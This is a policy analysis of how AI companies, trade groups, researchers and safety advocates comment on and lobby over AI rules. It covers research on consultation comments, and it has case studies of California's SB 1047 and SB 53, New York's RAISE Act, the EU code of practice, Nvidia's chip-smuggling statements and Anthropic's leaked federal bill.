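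Comments that are twice as long tend to have about 2.4 times as many citations, so Tran and colleagues compared commenters at equal comment length. The table gives the citation ratios, with business comments set at 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59† | 1.19† |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
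| Government | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84† |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13† | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

† The difference from business could be due to chance.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. The differences among universities, civil society, governments and trade associations were too small to rank them reliably.

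Trade associations mostly represent businesses, but their comments cited more than three times as many legal sources as comments from businesses did, and about the same amount of research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms write informally and their associations argue in the terms that agencies use. If so, a regulator who reads only the association's letter will get the legal case against a rule but may miss what individual firms know about complying with it.

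Of 779 commenters, 56% cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Businesses were no more likely to cite themselves than other types of organisation, which surprised Tran and colleagues because an earlier study of the food industry had found the opposite.

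When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, compared with 49% for civil society and 38% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research. They made up 42% of all research that commenters cited, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. A company's preprint about its own model may be the only published account of it. Such a preprint deserves some extra checking, but an agency that ignored preprints would miss a lot of recent work.

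### What a citation count misses

Counting citations can miss a firm's most valuable knowledge, which often has no source to cite. Suppose a university cites ten published papers on the risks of AI in hiring, and a company writes that a reporting scheme like the proposed one took its staff 300 hours last year. The university would score ten and the company zero, even though the agency could have found the papers in a library and could have learned about the 300 hours only from the company.

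A blanket opponent would also make unsourced claims, so a low citation count could come from a company with private knowledge or from one with nothing to say. The agency could tell them apart by asking for the time records.

Tran and colleagues conclude that their results give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through comments alone. I think this goes a bit further than the evidence, because they compared comments of equal length and left out supplementary attachments, which removed much of the volume that Wendy Wagner had warned about. Their results do count against the narrower claim that businesses put more research into their comments than anyone else.

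Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen a regulator's range of options, because these groups often cite every type of source. But a safety group could call every bill too weak and still cite forty sources of four types each time. They acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment supported or why commenters chose their sources.

They are more convincing when they point out that AI firms often ask for "evidence-based" policy yet cite fewer sources than almost everyone else. A company that asks regulators to wait for evidence could reasonably be expected to offer some of its own, whether or not it cites a source.

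### Ten thousand answers to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely, including those of 16 large technology companies. They also had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, label all the responses. The model sorted respondents into "Big Tech", "Small Tech" and "Civil Society" and gave each response up to two of six outlooks, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". It discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or vague.

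The labels make industry hard to compare with everyone else. "Civil Society" has 9,318 responses and includes individuals, banks and every trade association, so the US Chamber of Commerce is grouped with civil rights groups. "Big Tech" has 16. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis of the same responses by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), individuals submitted about 93% of the total. Around 95% of the individual submissions concerned copyright. The typical "Civil Society" response was therefore probably a short complaint about AI and artists' work.

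On a close reading, most of the companies wanted light regulation, and many wanted federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws on AI. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several venture capital firms warned about a patchwork of state rules. Microsoft, IBM and Workday favoured voluntary standards, particularly a risk-management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits.

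Beyond this, the companies disagreed. Meta opposed export controls on open model weights, the files that let anyone run a model, while Anthropic asked for export restrictions on some weights. Anthropic also said that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers like itself to test for them. The venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". But Andreessen Horowitz still wanted some law, under which the government would "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors".

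Many of these positions match the companies' business interests. Meta gave away model weights and opposed limits on them. Anthropic sold access to models whose weights it kept private, so restrictions on exporting weights would probably have hurt its business less than Meta's. Anthropic's support for compulsory testing is better evidence that it was selective about which rules it opposed, because it would have had to do the tests too.

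Carvão and colleagues conclude that current calls for light regulation are a disguised way of promoting no regulation. That may be true of some firms, but the letters aren't enough to establish it. An agency could find out only by proposing a light rule and seeing who still objected.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looked at 755 responses from organisations and found them split over how to govern AI. Many wanted some guardrails on high-risk uses, including some that otherwise agreed with the administration's aim of faster development. The final plan, published in July 2025, contained no such guardrails.

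IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations. 605 of the recommendations were about gathering evidence of AI risks, for instance through standard tests or incident reports. Companies developing the most advanced models tended to avoid that topic and write about infrastructure and deregulation. These companies know more about the risks than anybody else, but they could respond without mentioning risks and without hiding anything, because the White House hadn't asked an open question about risk. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, the plan was to sustain American dominance in AI and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation.

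*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the letters with those in the finished plan and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns, with individuals' concerns appearing less. The wording of the request also makes this finding harder to interpret. The companies may have persuaded the White House, or the White House may have agreed with them before it asked for comments.

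### Labels from language models

Carvão and colleagues tested their method by comparing two language models, which agreed on about 85% of the outlook labels. This agreement shows that the labels are repeatable, but they could still be wrong because two models can make the same mistake.

The European Commission's 2020–2021 consultation on AI regulation collected questionnaire answers and free text. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) examines the 348 submissions that contained both. A language model scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its results). Five runs gave almost identical scores, but these were barely correlated with the same respondents' questionnaire answers (0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability).

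The 38 business associations had the largest gap. Compared with other respondents, they appeared much more concerned in their texts than in their questionnaire answers. They may have played up their concern in writing because customers and investors might read it. But the gap could also come from a difference in what was measured. The model was told to assess whether a text talked about safety risks, while respondents reported in the questionnaire how concerned they were. An association that spent five pages arguing that the risks were small could therefore get a high score from the model. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina caution against treating the gap as evidence of strategy.

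The same doubt applies to any study that asks a model to judge a commenter's attitude. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that commercial models' assessments of AI legislation vary with the prompt and the model. Citations are easier to check, because a person can see whether the footnote is there. The software described in *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) makes topic labels easier to check too. It processed 4,322 responses to a European consultation on digital fairness and attached word-for-word quotations to the topics it found, so an official could read the passage and disagree with the label.

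### Whose views reach officials

The mix of advice varies a lot between forums. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that participants' accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. This is one researcher's interpretation, and some of those kinds of regulation may really have been infeasible.

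*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that when a US agency asked about open model weights in 2024, individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments and firms sent only 30. In a Colombian consultation, academics sent more than half of the 73 responses. Imbue, an AI company, read the individual comments on an earlier US request about AI accountability and found that they were overwhelmingly negative and focused far more on jobs and copyright than on uncontrollable systems. An official who had read only that docket might think hardly anyone was worried about losing control of AI.

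Some views also disappear when governments summarise what they receive. Canada's government used language models, with human review, to process more than 64,000 answers about its AI strategy. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) measured how similar in meaning each answer on two topics was to the nearest sentence of the official summary. On average, six randomly chosen answers would have represented the participants better than either summary did.

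Mahajan counts 16.9% of participants on one topic and 15.3% on the other as effectively excluded. Those totals mean little, because the cut-off was one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below that. Who was excluded matters more. On the topic of safety and trust, 88% of a group that distrusted technology and its oversight fell below the cut-off, compared with nobody in a group that wrote about building public trust. Part of the gap may come from tone, since an angry message and an official summary use different words.

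Some of the people left out of the summary rejected AI altogether, but others made specific complaints, for instance about how educational technology exploits data. An official who read only the summary would probably have missed those complaints.

### Do AI companies object to everything?

Firms that commented broadly prefer light regulation, but their positions vary. The industry as a whole doesn't appear to oppose every possible rule. The comments can't show whether any particular firm opposes every rule, because most of the evidence comes from responses to requests for information, which don't propose a rule to object to.

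Disagreement between firms also does not show that any of them is selective. Suppose eight of ten companies object to every proposal and the other two support every proposal. A researcher who read one docket would find a divided industry, but a regulator could learn nothing about the proposal from any of the ten. She needs to know whether the same company takes different positions on good and bad proposals.

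Companies may also respond differently to requests for information than to proposed rules. When there is no rule to challenge in court, a company has less reason to file every available objection, but it also has less reason to work out what a particular deadline would cost. Its answer may therefore be both friendlier and vaguer.

Tran and colleagues' collection could support a better test. Its 2,664 comments came from 1,799 commenters, so some organisations commented more than once. The researchers recorded what those organisations cited each time, but not whether they supported or opposed what the agency was considering.

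## Objections to AI laws and chip controls, case by case

A bill tests a company's objections better than a request for information does, because the bill's sponsor may rewrite it while the same companies are still lobbying. Anyone can then see whether a company's position changed with the text, and compare its claims about a clause with the clause itself.

### What critics said about SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in February 2024 to prevent catastrophes such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. It covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) summarised the text in June, after the state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The bill would require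 developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and certify their compliance each year. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee them.

Much of the opposition concerned what the bill would require. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares four of the most common claims with the bill's text.

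The bill required "reasonable assurance" from developers and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Critics nevertheless claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers rightly called virtually impossible. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made a better argument in an August letter to Wiener. It quoted the sentence about certainty and complained that the bill gave no other guidance on what "reasonable assurance" meant. The complaint was fair because courts had far less experience with this standard than with "reasonable care", which has hundreds of years of precedent.

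Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Developers did have to sign their certificates under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California requires stating something you know to be false, so an honest mistake about what a model might do would not count.

Andreessen Horowitz accepted most of this. It still worried that company officers would have to swear to matters of judgment, such as the size of a risk. Their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. Regulators should take this objection seriously because they would be reading the certificates.

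Critics of the shutdown requirement had found a real fault. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li said it would kill open-source AI, because a developer can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded. The Assembly committee had said in June that the open-source community could "rest easy", since the duty covered only models that developers controlled. But the definition in the same committee document said a developer must be able to stop the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that only the derivatives had to be under the developer's control. Brookings calls the text ambiguous, because unmodified copies of a model also counted as derivatives.

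Critics also said that the bill would burden startups, though Andreessen Horowitz's evidence for this was poor. The firm wrote in a letter that early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, and cited companies that had raised more than that from investors. But a startup can spend $100 million on several models without spending it on any one of them. The firm also counted three existing models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. In the bill, that threshold applied only to models made by fine-tuning (further training) a model that was already covered, and none of the three was made that way.

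The firm then argued that computing gets cheaper every year, so the bill would soon cover many startups. For a model trained from scratch, cheaper computing has the opposite effect, because $100 million buys a larger and larger model. But the argument was right for fine-tuning, because the June text set that threshold in operations, with no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million. If computing became ten times cheaper, it would cost about $3 million.

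The letter pointed out this gap but exaggerated it. It said the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill defined a developer as someone who used a large amount of computing power to train or fine-tune a model.

Wiener's staff could check all these claims by reading the bill, but not the letter's prediction that developers would leave California. The firm did offer one relevant precedent for that prediction. Apple and Meta had announced they would withhold some AI products from the European Union because of its rules.

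### The August amendments, and who changed position

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it would support SB 1047 if he amended it. Above all, it wanted the state to be able to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Wiener adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions in August. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes and describes them as responsive to critics. That description is unsurprising, since Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, but the changes were substantial.

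| Subject | Bill in June 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Its three main tasks go to an existing agency |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | Duties begin at $10 million |
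| Shutdown | "A covered model" | Only models the developer controls |
| Safety tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release |
| Prices | Uniform public price list | No such requirement |

Several of these changes corrected mistakes. Developers often can't specify every test before training, because they work out what to test as they go. Wiener dropped the price list after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. He had already fixed a fault in the May version that let a company alter somebody else's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it.

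On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Its position had changed after Wiener met many of the conditions it had named. A regulator could conclude that Anthropic's opposition had depended on the bill's contents.

She could not conclude that the new version was better for the public. Brookings judges that the limit on lawsuits, which Anthropic had asked for, significantly reduced the bill's protection. A company that wanted less legal exposure might have asked for the same limit whatever it believed about safety.

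Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator still opposed the bill. The amendments had addressed four of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints: they removed the perjury penalty, fixed the shutdown clause, added a minimum cost for fine-tuning and abolished the new division. But in its letter, the firm had not named a set of changes that would win its support. It had also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by interfering with interstate commerce, and that rules should apply when companies sell a product, not when they develop it. Redrafting particular clauses would not have satisfied those two objections.

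One would expect the firm's refusal to change its position from a blanket opponent, but also from a firm that sincerely thought the state should not regulate AI development at all. The two are hard to tell apart, and the difference hardly matters to a legislator deciding whether to amend a clause. OpenAI came out against the bill after the amendments, arguing mainly that Congress should handle the issue. Wiener could not address that objection by amending the bill either.

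In *SB 1047 is Amended*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball explained why he still opposed the amended bill. Some of his reasons were specific enough to check. For example, he said that the Frontier Model Division effectively survived, since a state board would help oversee guidance that courts might treat as binding. Calvin's list confirms that the amendments moved the division's main tasks rather than removing them.

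Ball also objected that the bill required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't provide "precise instructions" for a serious cyberattack, among other harms. Users could trick nearly any model of the time into doing so, depending on how a jury later interpreted "precise". Ball had hoped that a good safety plan would largely settle whether a developer was liable, as he understood Anthropic to have proposed, but in the final text the plan was only one of the things a court could consider. He feared that the makers of open models would in effect be liable for any catastrophe their models contributed to. Brookings partly supports this worry. It notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for under $2.50, so a jury might well find that releasing a dangerous one was careless.

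He also worried that developers would have to show California's attorney general their unredacted safety plans, some of which might contain classified details of weapons tests the companies had run with the federal government.

Ball opposed the bill mainly because he thought lawmakers should respond to known facts, and he did not think anyone had shown that AI models were dangerous enough to justify it. He wrote that he would change his mind if evidence appeared. He also wondered whether he was simply reacting badly to any compromise on a bill he had always thought fundamentally flawed. Critics rarely admit this, and it makes his other objections more believable. He seems to have been open to a compromise, since he had called Anthropic's letter sensible and had hoped for a workable deal.

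Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This was almost the reverse of the complaint that the bill would burden startups.

Legislators could have learned a lot from this fight by sorting the objections clause by clause. Andreessen Horowitz was wrong about much of the bill's scope, but it was right that the shutdown definition was flawed and that a cost floor was missing. Legislators could learn nothing about the bill's effects from the claim about jail, though it led Wiener to remove a penalty. Prosecutors would rarely have used that penalty, so removing it probably did little to weaken the bill.

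### The same companies on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly required large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It had no shutdown requirement and did not make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. Many of the same companies and groups lobbied on both bills, so their reactions to this milder one show which of them had objected to the specific contents of SB 1047.

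Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Ball, who had worked in the White House in the meantime, praised its drafters for respecting technical reality and showing restraint. His opposition had evidently depended on what a bill said, though a legislator who had read only his posts on SB 1047 might have doubted that. Meta had opposed SB 1047 but called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it on 29 September. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European commitments instead. After he signed the bill, OpenAI also praised it for moving towards agreement with federal rules.

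It is easier to welcome a law after losing the argument, so the statements by Meta and OpenAI are weaker evidence than Anthropic's, which came while the bill could still fail.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, lobbied against SB 53 as it had against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that SB 53 made some thoughtful allowances for startups but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop models. That September, its lawyers again argued that many state AI laws might interfere unconstitutionally with interstate commerce. They may be right about the law, but the argument applies to good and bad state laws alike, so it doesn't help legislators judge whether a law is good.

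New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Their version went further than California's SB 53 by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. One of its sponsors replied that it covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that made it much more like SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI then spoke well of it, while asking for a federal law.

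Leading the Future, a political fundraising group whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Assemblyman Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, as its first target when he ran for Congress. The group had more than $100 million behind it. An official could infer from spending on that scale that the donors cared a great deal about AI laws, but not which part of the RAISE Act they thought harmful. Like the German plastics makers who fought Hesse's PVC ban, they may mainly have feared that other states would copy the law. Brockman gave as an individual, so it would also have been wrong to treat his donation as OpenAI's position on the bill.

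California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act was due to follow a year later. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's published framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous about when those safeguards applied. Later that year, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

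This record can't show whether the warnings about SB 1047 were false, since that bill was much stricter and never took effect. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed in California, which counts against broader predictions that regulating developers would drive the leading labs out of the state. The dispute over OpenAI's framework suggests critics were right to worry about vague wording, though in this case OpenAI wrote the wording itself.

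### Threats and signatures in Europe

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He was worried that a draft would classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

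Nobody had changed the draft in those two days, so the remark was a weak threat. A regulator who had relaxed the law that week to keep OpenAI would have done so needlessly, because the company was staying anyway. Altman's full statement was conditional and mentioned technical limits, which made it more reasonable than most headlines suggested. The regulator could have asked which requirements OpenAI thought it could not meet, and why.

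OpenAI had been more specific in private. That June, *Time* reported that the company had sent European officials a paper in 2022 arguing that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, although people could use them in high-risk ways. Officials could weigh this argument on its merits, which they could hardly do with a threat to leave. The final Act did not treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, and instead gave such models their own duties.

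In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models could follow to show they were meeting those duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright.

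A company's signature is fairly weak evidence that it liked the code. The Act's duties applied whether or not a company signed, and signing was meant to make compliance simpler to prove. Google signed but complained that the code might slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. The French company Mistral signed soon after joining dozens of other European firms in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. A regulator could infer that these companies found the code tolerable compared with the alternative, which is useful to know because some people had called it unworkable.

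The Commission probably learned the most from xAI. By accepting the safety chapter and rejecting the others, the company showed that it had no general objection to rules on catastrophic risk. Its dislike of the copyright chapter is easier to explain by self-interest, because AI companies train their models on huge amounts of copyrighted text. The Commission learned much less from Meta, because Meta refused the whole code. Meta's objections were presumably sincere, since refusing meant giving up the simpler route to compliance, but that doesn't show they were correct.

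### Nvidia on smuggled chips

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, knew more about its customers than officials did, though it lost track of many chips once other companies built them into computers and resold them. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 2025) described plans for a law to verify where chips were after their sale, in response to reports of widespread smuggling.

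Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed such reports that month. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). He pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes, so nobody could hide it in a backpack. But smugglers can use a front company to buy the system openly in Southeast Asia and ship it on.

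Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the same month. Nvidia's best-known reply to such proposals was its August post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that any built-in means of disabling a chip remotely would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers had found serious flaws. Nvidia did accept optional monitoring software that customers controlled.

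Much of this opposition was to a kill switch, which the bill did not require. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill should not be read as requiring one. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which is more neutral, agrees that the draft did not make one mandatory.

But the bill also told the Commerce Department to study whether to add further mechanisms, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that these could include a kill switch. It also warns that hackers might exploit a location check to find chips used by the US military. Nvidia's fear of what might come next had some basis. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said he planned a stricter one requiring advanced chips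 to have a valid licence before they could connect.

Nvidia was also writing for a Chinese audience. A week before the August post, the Chinese government had summoned the company to explain the American tracking proposals, as Taipei Times (2025) reported, and Nvidia published the post in both English and Chinese. A public claim is more credible when it pleases one audience at the expense of another. Nvidia's claim may be true, but it doesn't gain credibility this way, because it both reassured Chinese buyers and argued against a US bill that the company disliked.

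The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that by December 2025 Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia announced the product that month as a service for monitoring temperature, power use and faults. Customers could choose to install it, and could view their chips grouped by physical location. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the announcement, and repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking.

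The product was consistent with Nvidia's August position, which had allowed for optional software. It was harder to reconcile with what Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, said three months later. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

Foster, however, recalls Nvidia's representatives reacting to the bill's requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to an interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster wanted the bill to pass, so he may remember the discussions in a way that favours it. But his account is consistent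 with Nvidia having already built a version of the technology.

The association may still have been partly right. Software that works for a cooperative customer might fail against a smuggler who refuses to install it or tampers with it, so it was fair to call a worldwide mandate "untested". Trade associations also objected that many data centres have no internet connection, but the bill let companies use physical inspections or signed statements about where the chips were.

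If Foster is right, a member of the association knew the measures were feasible while the association publicly doubted it. A legislator could have asked Nvidia to state in writing whether it could implement each of the bill's options, what that would cost, and how easily a smuggler could defeat them.

Huang changed his account of chip smuggling in December 2026. After Huang answered questions under oath in the House, Representative Greg Meeks said Huang now agreed that some chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", his first public admission, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

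Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and investors, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Huang replied, "It was not a lie." He said he had believed that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, was not diverting chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

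In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He argued that no company could stop smuggling alone, and offered to share information with the government. He said that Nvidia had developed and deployed its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, the company had presented it as a way to keep data centres running smoothly. Each description suited its audience, though the software can do both and Nvidia may have developed it further in the meantime.

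In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion, but his later defence, in his reply to Warren, concerned only one customer. He also testified that he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. An investigation doesn't prove smuggling, and he may have thought Megaspeed was innocent. But Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, a month after his public denial, because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors see some of its equipment.

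Senators have good reason to believe Huang's admission that smuggling happened, since it embarrassed him and hurt his company. His statements about what Nvidia knew at the time protect him, so they need checking against documents. To judge his May 2025 denial, officials could have asked which customers Nvidia had inspected, what its inspectors had found and who had refused inspection. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has now told Nvidia to preserve its records. The inspection reports on Megaspeed should show how much the company knew when Huang said there was no evidence.

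## Calls for AI regulation from safety groups and, in 2026, from the labs

Regulators can learn from a company's opposition to AI rules only if the company's position depends on what each rule contains. The same is true of groups that ask for rules.

### Do safety groups support every restriction?

The fight over SB 1047 gives some reason to think that safety groups back restrictions too readily. The campaign group Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill while it still had an ambiguous shutdown clause and no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Most of the public complaints about these faults came from opponents. Both groups kept supporting the bill after the August amendments weakened it, and Encode later co-sponsored the much milder SB 53. A legislator couldn't have told from Encode's support alone whether a bill was strict or well drafted.

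Backing a flawed bill can be sensible if the sponsors expect its author to fix it, as Wiener did. But if a group keeps quiet about the flaws, legislators will hear about them from opponents, who will mix real flaws with imaginary ones.

Some safety groups point out weaknesses in their own proposals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes several possible limits on AI development as imperfect proxies for the real aim of lowering risk. The group would prefer a cap on the risk itself, enforced by outside assessors, but warns that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to do competently. Its example is a rule requiring companies to keep existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a permanent catastrophe) below 1% a month, which would allow about 11% over a year.

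Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argue that weak regulation is as bad as none. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had opposed the ban in the *New York Times* and called for federal transparency rules. Brennan and colleagues agreed with him that companies should have to disclose more, but they feared a federal law that required only basic disclosures and stopped states from demanding anything stricter. As a precedent for weak laws with industry support, they cite a Microsoft-backed Washington state law on facial recognition, which provided for optional audits when many campaigners wanted to ban police use.

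The argument works for a federal law that overrides state laws, because the public is worse off if the law cancels more protection than it adds. It doesn't work for a weak law that leaves the states free to do more, and a group that always called such laws worthless would be a blanket opponent. Brennan and colleagues list what they want, including testing before release and stronger antitrust enforcement, but don't say which of these a bill would need to win their support. They also exaggerate when they accuse Sam Altman of lobbying against "a minor safety provision" in SB 1047, since OpenAI had opposed the whole bill.

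### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would check the models, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

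Many safety advocates attacked the draft. Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said it made him "viscerally angry". Legislators could learn little from his anger alone, but he and other critics also identified specific clauses they objected to. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the main complaints. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs.

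| What the draft contained | Advocates' objection | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators certify themselves, with no licence or set standards | They will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit | The revised text will make it clearer that states can set standards for evaluators |
| A court decides whether to block a model, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators | The burden of proof is too heavy for an emergency | The power needs a guard against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody uses it |
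| Federal law overrides some state laws on frontier AI | The federal standard is too weak to justify this | The wording was "not precise enough", and Anthropic will rewrite it |
| The government can act only above $1 billion or 50 casualties | The threshold is too high | The figures come from California law, but it is probably time to reconsider them |
| Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Only Congress could tighten the rules | Future proposals may address some remaining problems |

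Legislators could check most of these objections by reading the draft. Calvin pointed out, for example, that the draft told the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. This omission would be easy to correct, and it may matter less than he thought, since a judge would be unlikely to overlook a danger that Commerce had spent the hearing trying to prove.

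Calvin's more serious claim was that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. Whether he is right depends partly on what other powers the draft left in place, and accounts of that differ. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said it didn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls. A lawyer could probably resolve the disagreement by reading the draft.

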